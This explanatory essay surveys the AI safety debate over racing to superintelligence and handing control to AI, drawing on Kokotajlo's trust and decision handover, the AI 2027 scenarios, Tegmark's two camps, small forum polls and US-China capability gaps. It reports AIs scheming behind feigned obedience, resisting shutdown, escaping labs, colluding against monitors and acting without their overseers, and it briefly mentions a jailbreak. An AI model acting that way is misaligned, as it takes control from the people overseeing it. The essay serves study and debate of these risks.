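# Racing to an aligned superintelligence or refusing to hand control to AI: the disagreement among AI safety researchers

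## What would it mean to hand over control to AI?

In a handover, people give AI systems a position of trust, the power to make decisions, or both. Many sources call this a "handoff" or "deference" instead. Some researchers who believe that advanced AI could end in catastrophe expect to do this deliberately, because they think capable and well-intentioned AI would manage the remaining dangers better than people can. Others consider the handover itself one of the dangers.

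The disagreement reached the general press in November 2026. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a common hope in San Francisco that humanity will survive by entrusting its future to AI, and helped to spread the name "handoverism" for it. Two weeks later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives at other companies were attacking the view, common inside Claude's developer Anthropic, that people should cede some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control. Amodei has since rejected handover himself, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, disputes his denial. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI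 Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, sees a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over the running of companies and governments. He told a Harvard audience that people share this view because they think the takeover is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

Part of the disagreement is about what "handing over control" means. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that AI obviously has some decision-making power already, since his own coding agent is making decisions while he writes. Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to that, so more specific terms are needed to describe what they do object to.

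### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it slightly more strictly, as AI that is vastly better than any human expert wherever that is possible (it isn't in tic-tac-toe, for example). He adds that a system can meet this definition and still be far less powerful than AI could become.

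An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what the intended people want, even when they cannot check its work. Meeting that last condition is most of the difficulty. A developer can check whether a program runs, but nobody can look up whether a company's safety strategy is sound, and an AI that aimed only to seem helpful could write a strategy that is persuasive but bad.

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by the people it answers to. It might do so without sharing their values, as a civil servant carries out policies he would never have chosen. A scheming AI, by contrast, hides its real aims and behaves well until misbehaving would serve them. A record of good conduct, the most natural evidence of trustworthiness, can't rule out scheming, because a schemer would build up the same record. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a technical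 plan by the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, puts scheming at the bottom of a scale of alignment. It puts robust corrigibility near the top, one step below an AI that would serve what humanity would want on reflection.

Carlsmith says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers that hold it. He uses "loss of control" for the extreme case, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. By this definition, people who voluntarily give AI power have not lost control, but they have made losing it easier. An AI can more easily sabotage a laboratory's security if it already does most of the security work, or coerce people if it already runs the police. Carlsmith therefore arranges scenarios by how much of their power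 the AIs were given and how much they seized. The scenarios range from an AI breaking out of a sealed laboratory to AIs turning on people after running companies, courts and armies with everyone's permission. Gradual disempowerment is a separate worry, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any AI seizing power.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the same. This could make progress too fast for people to follow, and it lets one generation of AI shape the aims of the next. Lead time is how long a developer can slow down before a rival catches up. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan is for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. Outside risks are dangers from sources other than the developer's own AI, such as a rival's AI, war or engineered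 disease. A developer with a short lead and large outside risks may want to rely on AI sooner than it otherwise would.

### Trust handover and decision handover

Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes two kinds of handover. A trust handover happens when AI systems become able to seize control if they choose to, so that people depend on their not choosing to. A decision handover happens when AI systems make the important decisions, in law or in practice, even if a person still signs off on them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. He posted the piece in March 2026 as a rough draft for comment.

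Trust handovers and decision handovers can both be small. In Kokotajlo's example, a programmer has Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write most of a program. Anthropic's own security tests indicate that the model could have planted vulnerabilities that the programmer would not notice, so the programmer makes a small trust handover by relying on it not to. The programmer then makes a small decision handover by no longer choosing how to organise the files, giving the agent only a general goal, and pressing tab to accept every suggestion that doesn't look insane within two seconds.

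For the large examples he uses *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story. It has a "race" ending, in which AIs take over the world, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. By September 2027 in the story, a fictional company runs many thousands of copies of Agent-4, a system that is superhuman at programming and hacking. Agent-4 helps to secure the network it runs on, advises the company's leaders on strategy, and is responsible for designing and aligning its own successor. This is a large trust handover because, although Agent-4 seems loyal, if it is not, the company is finished and quite possibly so is everyone else.

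In the slowdown ending, the large handover of decisions comes in July 2028. The American superintelligences, called Safer-4, obey a human Oversight Committee. They have also negotiated a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart on their own, and the committee did not object. Whenever it had objected before, Safer-4 had patiently explained why the committee was wrong, and the members had wasted some time before agreeing.

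Nobody overrules the committee in this story, and Kokotajlo's definition does not require anyone to. He compares the situation to a child king who leaves the kingdom to a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind. We can therefore test for a decision handover by asking whose thinking a forecaster would need to understand. One commenter extended this to what they called "epistemic handoff". A president who makes every decision himself, but relies on briefings that Agent-4 wrote, may have handed over his decisions without noticing.

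### Why a trustworthy AI may still be the wrong one to put in charge

Kokotajlo thinks that, to a first approximation, people should hand over trust only to trustworthy AIs, but that handing over decisions requires more than trustworthiness. He compares this to the board of a fast-growing nonprofit hiring a chief executive. Some candidates might lie to the board, scheme against its members and prove impossible to fire. Even a candidate who would never do any of this and would always obey orders might have a different philosophy from the board's, or a greater appetite for risk, and take the organisation somewhere the board never wanted to go. An AI could likewise be honest and obedient, and so pose no risk of a coup, but have different long-term goals from the people it serves. If they let it decide everything, the results would get worse from their point of view even if it never disobeyed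 them.

Greenblatt, whose proposals for safer deference appear in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, replied under the post that a full decision handover probably has to meet three conditions to go well. The AIs must be wise and competent even at open-ended tasks whose results are very hard to check, they must actually be trying to do what people want on those tasks, and they must not be seeking power for their own ends. He suspects that competence and honest effort will be harder to achieve in practice than avoiding power-seeking, which gets most of the attention.

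He also disagreed about trust. He thinks it may well be right to hand over trust while there is still a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo had allowed that in an arms race on the brink of a world war, people might have no better option than to put AIs in charge of research, diplomacy and military strategy, and might have no way to hand over those decisions without handing over trust as well. He gives another reason, unrelated to competence. The United States and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty permanently, and neither can trust the other's people to keep such a promise, but suitably trained AIs might keep it.

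### The four combinations

People can hand over trust to AIs while still making the decisions themselves. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs are on course, from about September 2027, to take over. For several months afterwards they pretend to be obedient, while chief executives and politicians keep arguing with each other and issuing orders, which the AIs carry out.

Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine handing over decisions at full scale without also handing over trust. AIs would make all the important decisions, but other AIs and human monitors would watch them so expertly that any attempt to take over would fail. He therefore treats decision handover as the more intense step, which usually comes after trust handover, possibly long after. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model a small-scale version, in which a designer lets an AI make a risky choice, such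 as whom to treat with a drug, without knowing whether it shares her aims. She limits the damage beforehand by constraining how many people the AI may treat and how informative its data are. The best limits on data are lopsided. For example, the AI may learn a good deal about who would benefit from the treatment but little about whom it would harm, because a hostile AI could use precise data on harm to pick its victims.

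Suppose a hospital lets an AI run much of its patients' care because the evidence favours the AI over the doctors and nurses. The hospital would be giving the AI both the authority to make decisions and the ability to easily kill the patients if it decided to.

A laboratory that uses a model only for safety tests in a sealed environment has handed over neither, provided that the model is too weak to escape. Carlsmith's spectrum includes an AI that does escape from such a laboratory and takes over. By Kokotajlo's definition, its makers had been trusting it all along without meaning to.

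### How handovers differ

People can trust AI, and hand decisions to it, to different degrees. They might depend on a single copy of a single model that guards a network, or on many models from many companies that monitor one another and could betray people only by colluding. A takeover might be easy for the AIs, or possible but unlikely to succeed. An AI might act with no human approval, like an autonomous drone in combat, or it might have to satisfy reviewers who have strong opinions and work hard on each decision. Kokotajlo notes that if the reviewers work hard enough, nobody has handed over the decision. Redwood Research adds that people can defer to AI task by task, relying on it in some domains that are hard to check while still doing the work themselves in others.

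Handovers also differ in scale and scope. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* lists a company, a government, a coalition of governments and humanity as a whole among those who might hand over control. A company could let AIs make its internal decisions about research, safety and the release of new models while its staff handle dealings with governments and the public, or it could hand over everything. Letting AI set a company's research priorities is so different from letting it set humanity's laws that an argument against one may not apply to the other.

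AIs that are too weak would do safety research and strategy badly, but stronger ones are harder for people to supervise. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore define a minimum handover level, the lowest general capability at which AIs could take over this work if they were also aligned. By default, they advise stopping general capability increases at that level and spending most of the remaining lead time making those AIs fit for the role before handing over.

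Some handovers might be reversible. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that there is enough of a chance AIs will hand decisions back that people should keep their decision-making institutions in place meanwhile. A commenter replied that this would not be enough, because after a handover people would mostly review proposals, and reviewing plans does not exercise the ability to make them. Their reviews might still seem competent long after they had lost that ability, and if the AIs were doing well, nothing would expose the loss. On this view, a handover could be easy to reverse in its first month but very hard to reverse by its tenth year, even if the rules stayed the same.

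Handovers also vary in how public they are, and outsiders may not know that a company has handed anything over. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants governments to get regular reports on how much of the relevant work AI companies have automated.

### Are the terms too slippery?

A commenter, Onni, found both terms in Kokotajlo's distinction hard to define. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its board and shareholders spend little time watching them. Yet it seems odd to say that shareholders have "handed off trust", because everyone has such strong incentives not to wreck the firm. Similarly, workers and officials could expropriate society's owners of capital if they all acted together. Kokotajlo had also named mutual monitoring among AIs as a way to avoid a trust handover, then described something very similar as one extreme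 of a trust handover.

Onni feared that, in practice, people would switch between a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim, that AIs running an automated economy could take over if they all suddenly coordinated, is nearly undeniable. It does not imply the strong claim, that people are bound to make a very risky handover, but someone who uses one term for both can defend the weak claim and still assert the strong one. And unless somebody specifies what counts as trust handover, nobody can show that a prediction of it by a given date was wrong.

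Kokotajlo liked the comparison with workers, admitted that it left him dissatisfied with his proposal, and asked for better words. He did not accept that the concepts are unfalsifiable, though he would like them to be easier to measure. He told another reader that when he objects that somebody's plan is to hand over control to AI as soon as possible, he expects the reply that the AIs will still be in the datacentre and humans will make all the important decisions. He wants a separate name for trust so that this reply no longer works.

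Onni suggested asking instead how much oversight people keep, how carefully they have designed the checks and balances, and whether power sits with one AI or with many that compete. An outsider could hope to observe these things, and they have familiar human counterparts, such as a board reluctant to interfere with a brilliant chief executive. But they leave out how capable the AI is, and checks that are ample for one model can be useless for its successor. Kokotajlo remarked elsewhere in the discussion that developers might already have given up on controlling their AIs without having handed over trust, because the AIs are too weak to take over.

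The comparison with a workforce is also limited, because employees are separate people with separate interests, and a plotter has to win them over one at a time. Agent-4 is thousands of copies of one system, so if one copy has the goal of ruining the company, the others probably do too. Onni's question about one AI or many captures this difference better than the word "trust" does.

### Too early and too late

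Kokotajlo's group expects most of the powerful actors in charge of AI to trust it too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, but to hand over decisions too late, keeping a "human in the loop" long after that human mostly gets in the way. In between, there could be an awkward period in which superhuman AIs run their own datacentres and improve themselves, and so could take over the world if they tried, yet problems they could solve much faster go unsolved until people deal with them.

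Competition is the main reason to expect people to trust AIs early. *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario that recommends an international slowdown, predicts that the leader of the race will have only a small lead and will not slow down alone. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Larsen make a similar guess about companies and doubt that there will be a deliberate handover. They expect companies to raise capability past the relevant thresholds, and people to drop out of the decisions as they become too slow to follow what is happening.

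These guesses are not independent, since Greenblatt, Larsen and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040* together. The guesses also rest on a reading of incentives that nobody has been able to test. The complaint about lateness assumes that the AIs would by then make better decisions than people, by people's own standards, and Kokotajlo himself is not confident of that. If people had honest and obedient AIs but were unsure of the AIs' values, they might have good reason to keep the large decisions for themselves for quite a while.

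## Who disagrees with whom?

The best-known account of the disagreement covers whether to race to superintelligence but not whether to hand control to AI. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides the community into Camp A, which would "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, which would not race. Max Tegmark is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and he sympathizes with Camp B. He posted the piece in October 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers hold many of their debates.

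### Tegmark's two camps

Members of Camp A, as Tegmark describes them, think that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. They usually blame this inevitability on some combination of capitalism, weak regulation, China and "Moloch", which is forum shorthand for competition that drives everyone to an outcome nobody wants. Members of Camp B expect a race to produce something uncontrollable, and they fear extinction, disempowerment or a dictatorship like the one in *1984*.

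He adds that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments and self-regulation by companies, while Camp B tends to want binding standards like those of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency keeps a medicine off the market until independent experts have approved it. Tegmark expects that under such standards companies would still build powerful tools for science, medicine and even military dominance, but would not build full superintelligence until they could show that it met the standards. He notes that people disagree about whether anyone ever could.

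### How the field came to split

Some of the people who now want to stop work towards superintelligence once wanted to speed it up. Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several years as an "accelerationist" who hoped to create AI as quickly as possible, he recalls in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares. He changed his mind when he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". For some time afterwards, he still hoped that his group, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would build a friendly AI before anybody built an unfriendly one. He and Soares now urge people to stay well away from anything that brings superintelligence even slightly closer.

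OpenAI made the most public attempt to align superintelligence by a deadline. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems within four years. The team planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher and hand much of the safety research over to it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) cite the announcement in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* to illustrate the belief that developers will be able to control a superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike said publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

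In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark points out that people from both camps signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and strong public support. Tegmark says that he personally invited the chief executive of every leading American AI company to sign, and that none did.

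Amodei, who signed in 2023 but not in 2025, denies that his strategy is a race to finish a safe AI before careless builders finish a dangerous one. He has long called it a "Race to the Top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that he means Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. When new employees say that one of these practices attracted them, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.

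He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He also calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. So he does want to win a race, and he shares one of the standard reasons Tegmark attributes to Camp A, competition with China. His policy proposals fit Camp A badly. The same essay proposes legislation with outside testing, resident inspectors and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, whereas Tegmark's Camp A prefers voluntary commitments.

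### Are two camps enough?

People can refuse to sign the 2025 statement without wanting to race. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote under Tegmark's post that he favours thoughtful regulation but would not sign. He argued that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how to tell work on it from work on AI in general, and that a prohibition would probably drive development into secrecy. Another commenter, who had signed in 2023, liked the condition about safety but not the one about public support, and listed good things that the public had opposed, such as the smallpox vaccine and seatbelt laws. Tegmark replied to the complaint about vagueness that experts can settle the definitions once the political will for a ban exists. An employee of a leading company also told Tegmark that he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career.

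Raemon, a regular on the forum, disliked being asked to choose a side and thought the title encouraged people to form factions instead of examining a particular belief. He also pointed out that the division hides the difference between never building superintelligence and not building it until that is safe. Others replied that this difference has no practical consequences yet. PauseAI and Stop AI, two protest groups, disagree about what should happen after a moratorium, but both want the moratorium first. The replies seem right about the choice between racing and stopping this year. But the difference matters a great deal for handover, because someone who is waiting for safe superintelligence may intend to put it in charge.

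Some readers could not place themselves in either camp. One wanted people to try hard for global coordination and invest in safety in case that fails, without relatively responsible developers stopping on their own in the meantime. Another proposed a Group C for people who are too uncertain about both alignment and international agreement to give up on either, and who want enough resources for both. The commenter TsviBT replied that Group C is fake because nearly everyone who claims to belong to it supports racing in practice. Asked to name prominent members, the other side pointed to staff at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that has paid for technical safety research, public education and work that could lead to international agreements. TsviBT's suspicion is hard to test from outside, but an organisation's spending is at least better evidence than what its staff say about themselves.

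*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply posted the same month, replaces the camps with two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build an aligned superintelligence later, from a better position. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The writer, a self-described alignment pessimist, thinks that people choose whichever plan looks less hopeless to them, and that most could support both. Since Plan 2 seems to get far more money, extra effort on Plan 1 could be worthwhile even for someone who expects it to fail. The writer fears that demanding to know which side people are on will push sincere supporters of Plan 2 towards colleagues who want to build superintelligence first for the status and have convinced themselves that they are the safest people to do it.

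One reader answered that the plans do conflict, because anyone who has given up on stopping the race and trusts their own alignment work has a reason to speed up. How much the plans conflict depends on who is choosing. A foundation can split its budget between them, and a researcher can work on one and sign a petition for the other, but a company has to choose between them when it decides whether to train its next model.

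### What two small polls found

Two forum polls give a rough idea of where ordinary readers stand. In *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, about 30 LessWrong users voted on a range of positions. A reader posted the results in the comments under Tegmark's piece, but the poll was online by August 2025, so Tegmark's framing cannot have influenced the votes. The most popular option was to pause AI now if the whole world does. Voters also strongly supported making progress very slow, and pausing if AI causes a major disaster or greatly speeds up its own development. Hardly any wanted one country to pause alone, and voters strongly opposed never building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas).

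The companion survey, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, ran on the forum of the effective altruism movement, which directs much of the charitable money in AI safety. Its 39 voters each chose a point on a scale of 21 positions:

| Position | Share of 39 votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% |
| Other regulation | 31% |
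| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate in a safe American laboratory | 5% |

About three in five would accept a pause or a permanent ban, but only two in five wanted to stop immediately. On another question, which received 27 votes, between 67% and 74% thought it acceptable to work at an AI company in some role, and about half of those did not mind if the job was making AI more capable. The pollster suggested that these results may seem mismatched because the jobs question was about what is permissible, while the policy question was about what would be best.

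These numbers are weak evidence. The voters selected themselves, and 13% of 39 is five people. The pollster acknowledged that the scale also forced some voters to average several views into one point. The polls are some evidence against the claim that these communities mostly want to race, but they provide little evidence about the people who run the companies or control the largest budgets. No option covered the other half of the present question, whether AI should eventually make society's important decisions, although some would restrict AI agents or autonomous programming.

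### Speed and authority are separate questions

People who agree about how fast to build AI often disagree about whether humans should ever hand control to it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop because they object to rushing, but they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and they are optimistic about a superintelligence "steering the world toward wonderful ends". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team similarly propose an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances only until development can go ahead without risks such as extinction and misuse.

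Anthony Aguirre, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, also opposes the race. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues for powerful tools that people control, rather than autonomous general intelligence. Tegmark, by contrast, would allow a superintelligence that met agreed safety standards, but he does not say in his post how much it should then decide.

The AI Futures Project also wants to delay superintelligence and expects people to hand control to AIs afterwards. In its *AI 2040* scenario, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. One of them wrote in a discussion of the scenario that Plan S, a longer halt the project also sketches, is a serious proposal and might even be better. But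 according to another comment from the project, people are "mostly" handing off to the AIs by the scenario's epilogue, provided that the AIs have become good enough at philosophy, which the commenter thinks may be very difficult.

Greenblatt is harder to classify as for or against racing. He thinks a developer that can't get more time should probably defer fully to AIs only slightly above the minimum level for handover. But he also writes, in Redwood Research's proposal, that doing this in a rush "poses huge risks" and that more time would be "highly preferable". He would have the AIs manage the dangers while people still decide long-run questions of value, such as how Earth should be governed and what to do with the resources of space.

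The most enthusiastic supporter of handover says little about speed. Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) that AIs could become wiser and more virtuous decision-makers than people. He describes his piece as "primarily about whether to hand off and not when". Before any large handover, he wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. This position is compatible with a long pause, although he worries that measures to prevent handover in the short term would make it less likely ever to happen.

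| Who | How fast to build superintelligence | Should AI make the important decisions? | In their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for developers who want to stay ahead | Keep building, but slow down for the most dangerous stretch | No, he says, though critics doubt him | Pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" |
| Greenblatt | Buy more time if possible | Yes on safety and strategy, no on long-run values | Deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" |
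| AI Futures Project | Delay until 2040, perhaps longer | Mostly yes, once AIs are competent enough | "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Stop until people can do it properly | They would welcome an aligned superintelligence that steers the world | Never creating such minds would be "a great tragedy" |
| Tegmark | Wait until it meets binding safety standards | Left open | "powerful yet controllable AI tools" |
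| Aguirre | Build controllable tools instead | No | "Keep the Future Human" |
| Adelstein | Sets conditions but no date | Yes, most of the high-stakes ones | "whether to hand off and not when" |

The campaign for a ban therefore includes people who want humans to stay in charge and people who are waiting for a better successor. They can work together as long as nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. If somebody learned how, Yudkowsky might have more in common with Adelstein than with Aguirre.

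Sorting people by their predictions doesn't reveal this difference either. Amadori and colleagues divide expert opinion into three doctrines. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever builds superintelligence first will control it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of it and probably die or be permanently disempowered. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work but transform the world less radically. Adelstein doesn't clearly fit any of these, because he expects very powerful AI and hopes that people will not keep control of it. Amadori and colleagues count gradually ceding control to AI systems among the routes to catastrophe, but Adelstein thinks a handover to the right AIs could happen in much the same way and be the best outcome available.

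## Why would people who fear AI still build superintelligence quickly?

People who think AI could end in catastrophe, and build it anyway, usually rely on some version of this race argument:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one careful developer does.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. A careful builder in a democracy would do better with that advantage than the likely alternative.
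4. A builder with a lead can spend some of it on safety.
5. So careful builders should get ahead and stay ahead.

The best-known current defence is Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", because others would keep building it. His November essay adds that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", which is the reason to prefer a careful builder. He wants democracies to stay ahead, but he doesn't conclude that anyone should rush.

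Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes the fullest case that an early lead can last. The idea of using a lead to improve safety is older. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely so that it could later "cash in" parts of its lead, for example by doing extra alignment work while AI was rapidly improving itself. He wanted it to then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote his proposal in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and criticise most of its assumptions.

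### Will somebody build it anyway?

For a single company, this premise is hard to deny. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would go on training models. For the United States, whether it holds depends mostly on China, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the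 United States is racing.

Public behaviour is weak evidence about a government's secret plans. The race argument also doesn't depend on China aiming for superintelligence. It may hold as long as Chinese companies stay close behind the best American models, however capable those become.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Several groups have tried to measure that distance. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks models with an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, evaluated a leading Chinese model in April. Britain's AI Security Institute tracks how well "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, perform on hacking tasks. Its latest results are in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026). The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap for open-weight models is a rough guide to China's.

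| Source | Comparison | Gap behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models on hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |

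These figures can vary by several months depending on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private questions and 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure is probably more accurate.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's recent flagship Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have disappeared. But UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 performed "significantly below" the latest frontier models. K3's successor, released in October, did about as well on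 three simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, so UK AISI thinks the gap has stayed roughly the same.

China seems to have lost ground in general ability since. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that American models hold all top ten places on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best Chinese model trails the leader by 18 points, up from 4 in January. Part of that increase comes from a change to the index, which now gives more weight to private questions and complex agent tasks. But the most recent part looks real, because in little more than a month the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

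Chinese developers also depend on American technology. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes widespread "distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's answers. For example, researchers in Shanghai took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and further trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips.

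Chinese AI companies also depend on chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to at least twelve if it loses all access to overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the American government and American companies clamping down on chips and distillation at the same time.

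This dependence weakens the claim that China would build superintelligence soon whatever the Americans did. If Chinese companies learn partly from American models, they advance faster when American companies do and have less to copy when American companies slow down. But copying is easier than discovering, so Chinese companies could keep catching up during an American pause. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger, though how long an American slowdown could last depends heavily on it.

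### Does being first give a lasting advantage?

Anthropic argues that an advantage in computing power compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better algorithms sooner, and its stronger models then help build their successors. The company cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It thinks that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would gain commercially from both measures, but the Chinese executives it cites also call the chip shortage a serious constraint.

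Yet the same paper objects to the word "race", because it suggests a finish line where one side wins permanently. In its pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese developers are only a few months behind because American policymakers left loopholes open. So Anthropic is defending an advantage that lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. Even a temporary lead could matter. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had been first to build Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and combines software vulnerabilities on its own, the Chinese state could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable model.

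Others expect a more permanent advantage, because a superintelligence could find every hidden submarine or stop every missile, leaving a rival without a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this, and that other analysts expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives much of an advantage.

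The prospect of a decisive advantage is also dangerous because it gives a rival a reason to attack before the leading country obtains it. Rendall and colleagues consider such a war unlikely for now, since political leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. It would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Governments can't measure AI capability the way they can count missiles, so both might enter a crisis over Taiwan believing that they would win. This is a problem for supporters of racing, because the race could start a war if being first is decisive, and coming second is less of a disaster if it isn't.

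### Does it matter who builds it?

Anthropic wants democracies to lead for two reasons. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that need. Chinese developers also seem less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of last year, and a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

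*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that a government that represses its own people isn't necessarily a threat to other countries. Amodei concedes that Chinese citizens would probably suffer most from AI-enabled repression, but Anthropic's paper says China already exports its surveillance technology to other autocrats. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States. They add that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Defenders of the race therefore have to compare the actual governments that would be in charge, not just democracy and tyranny in general.

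Yudkowsky and Soares think this comparison is irrelevant. In *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, a page of the online supplement to their book, they argue that modern techniques do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Physicists understood the Chernobyl reactor well, and its operators ignored the safety manuals, but nobody knows enough to write such a manual for AI, and good intentions can't replace that knowledge. "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest", they write, and they conclude that everyone dies no matter who wins the race.

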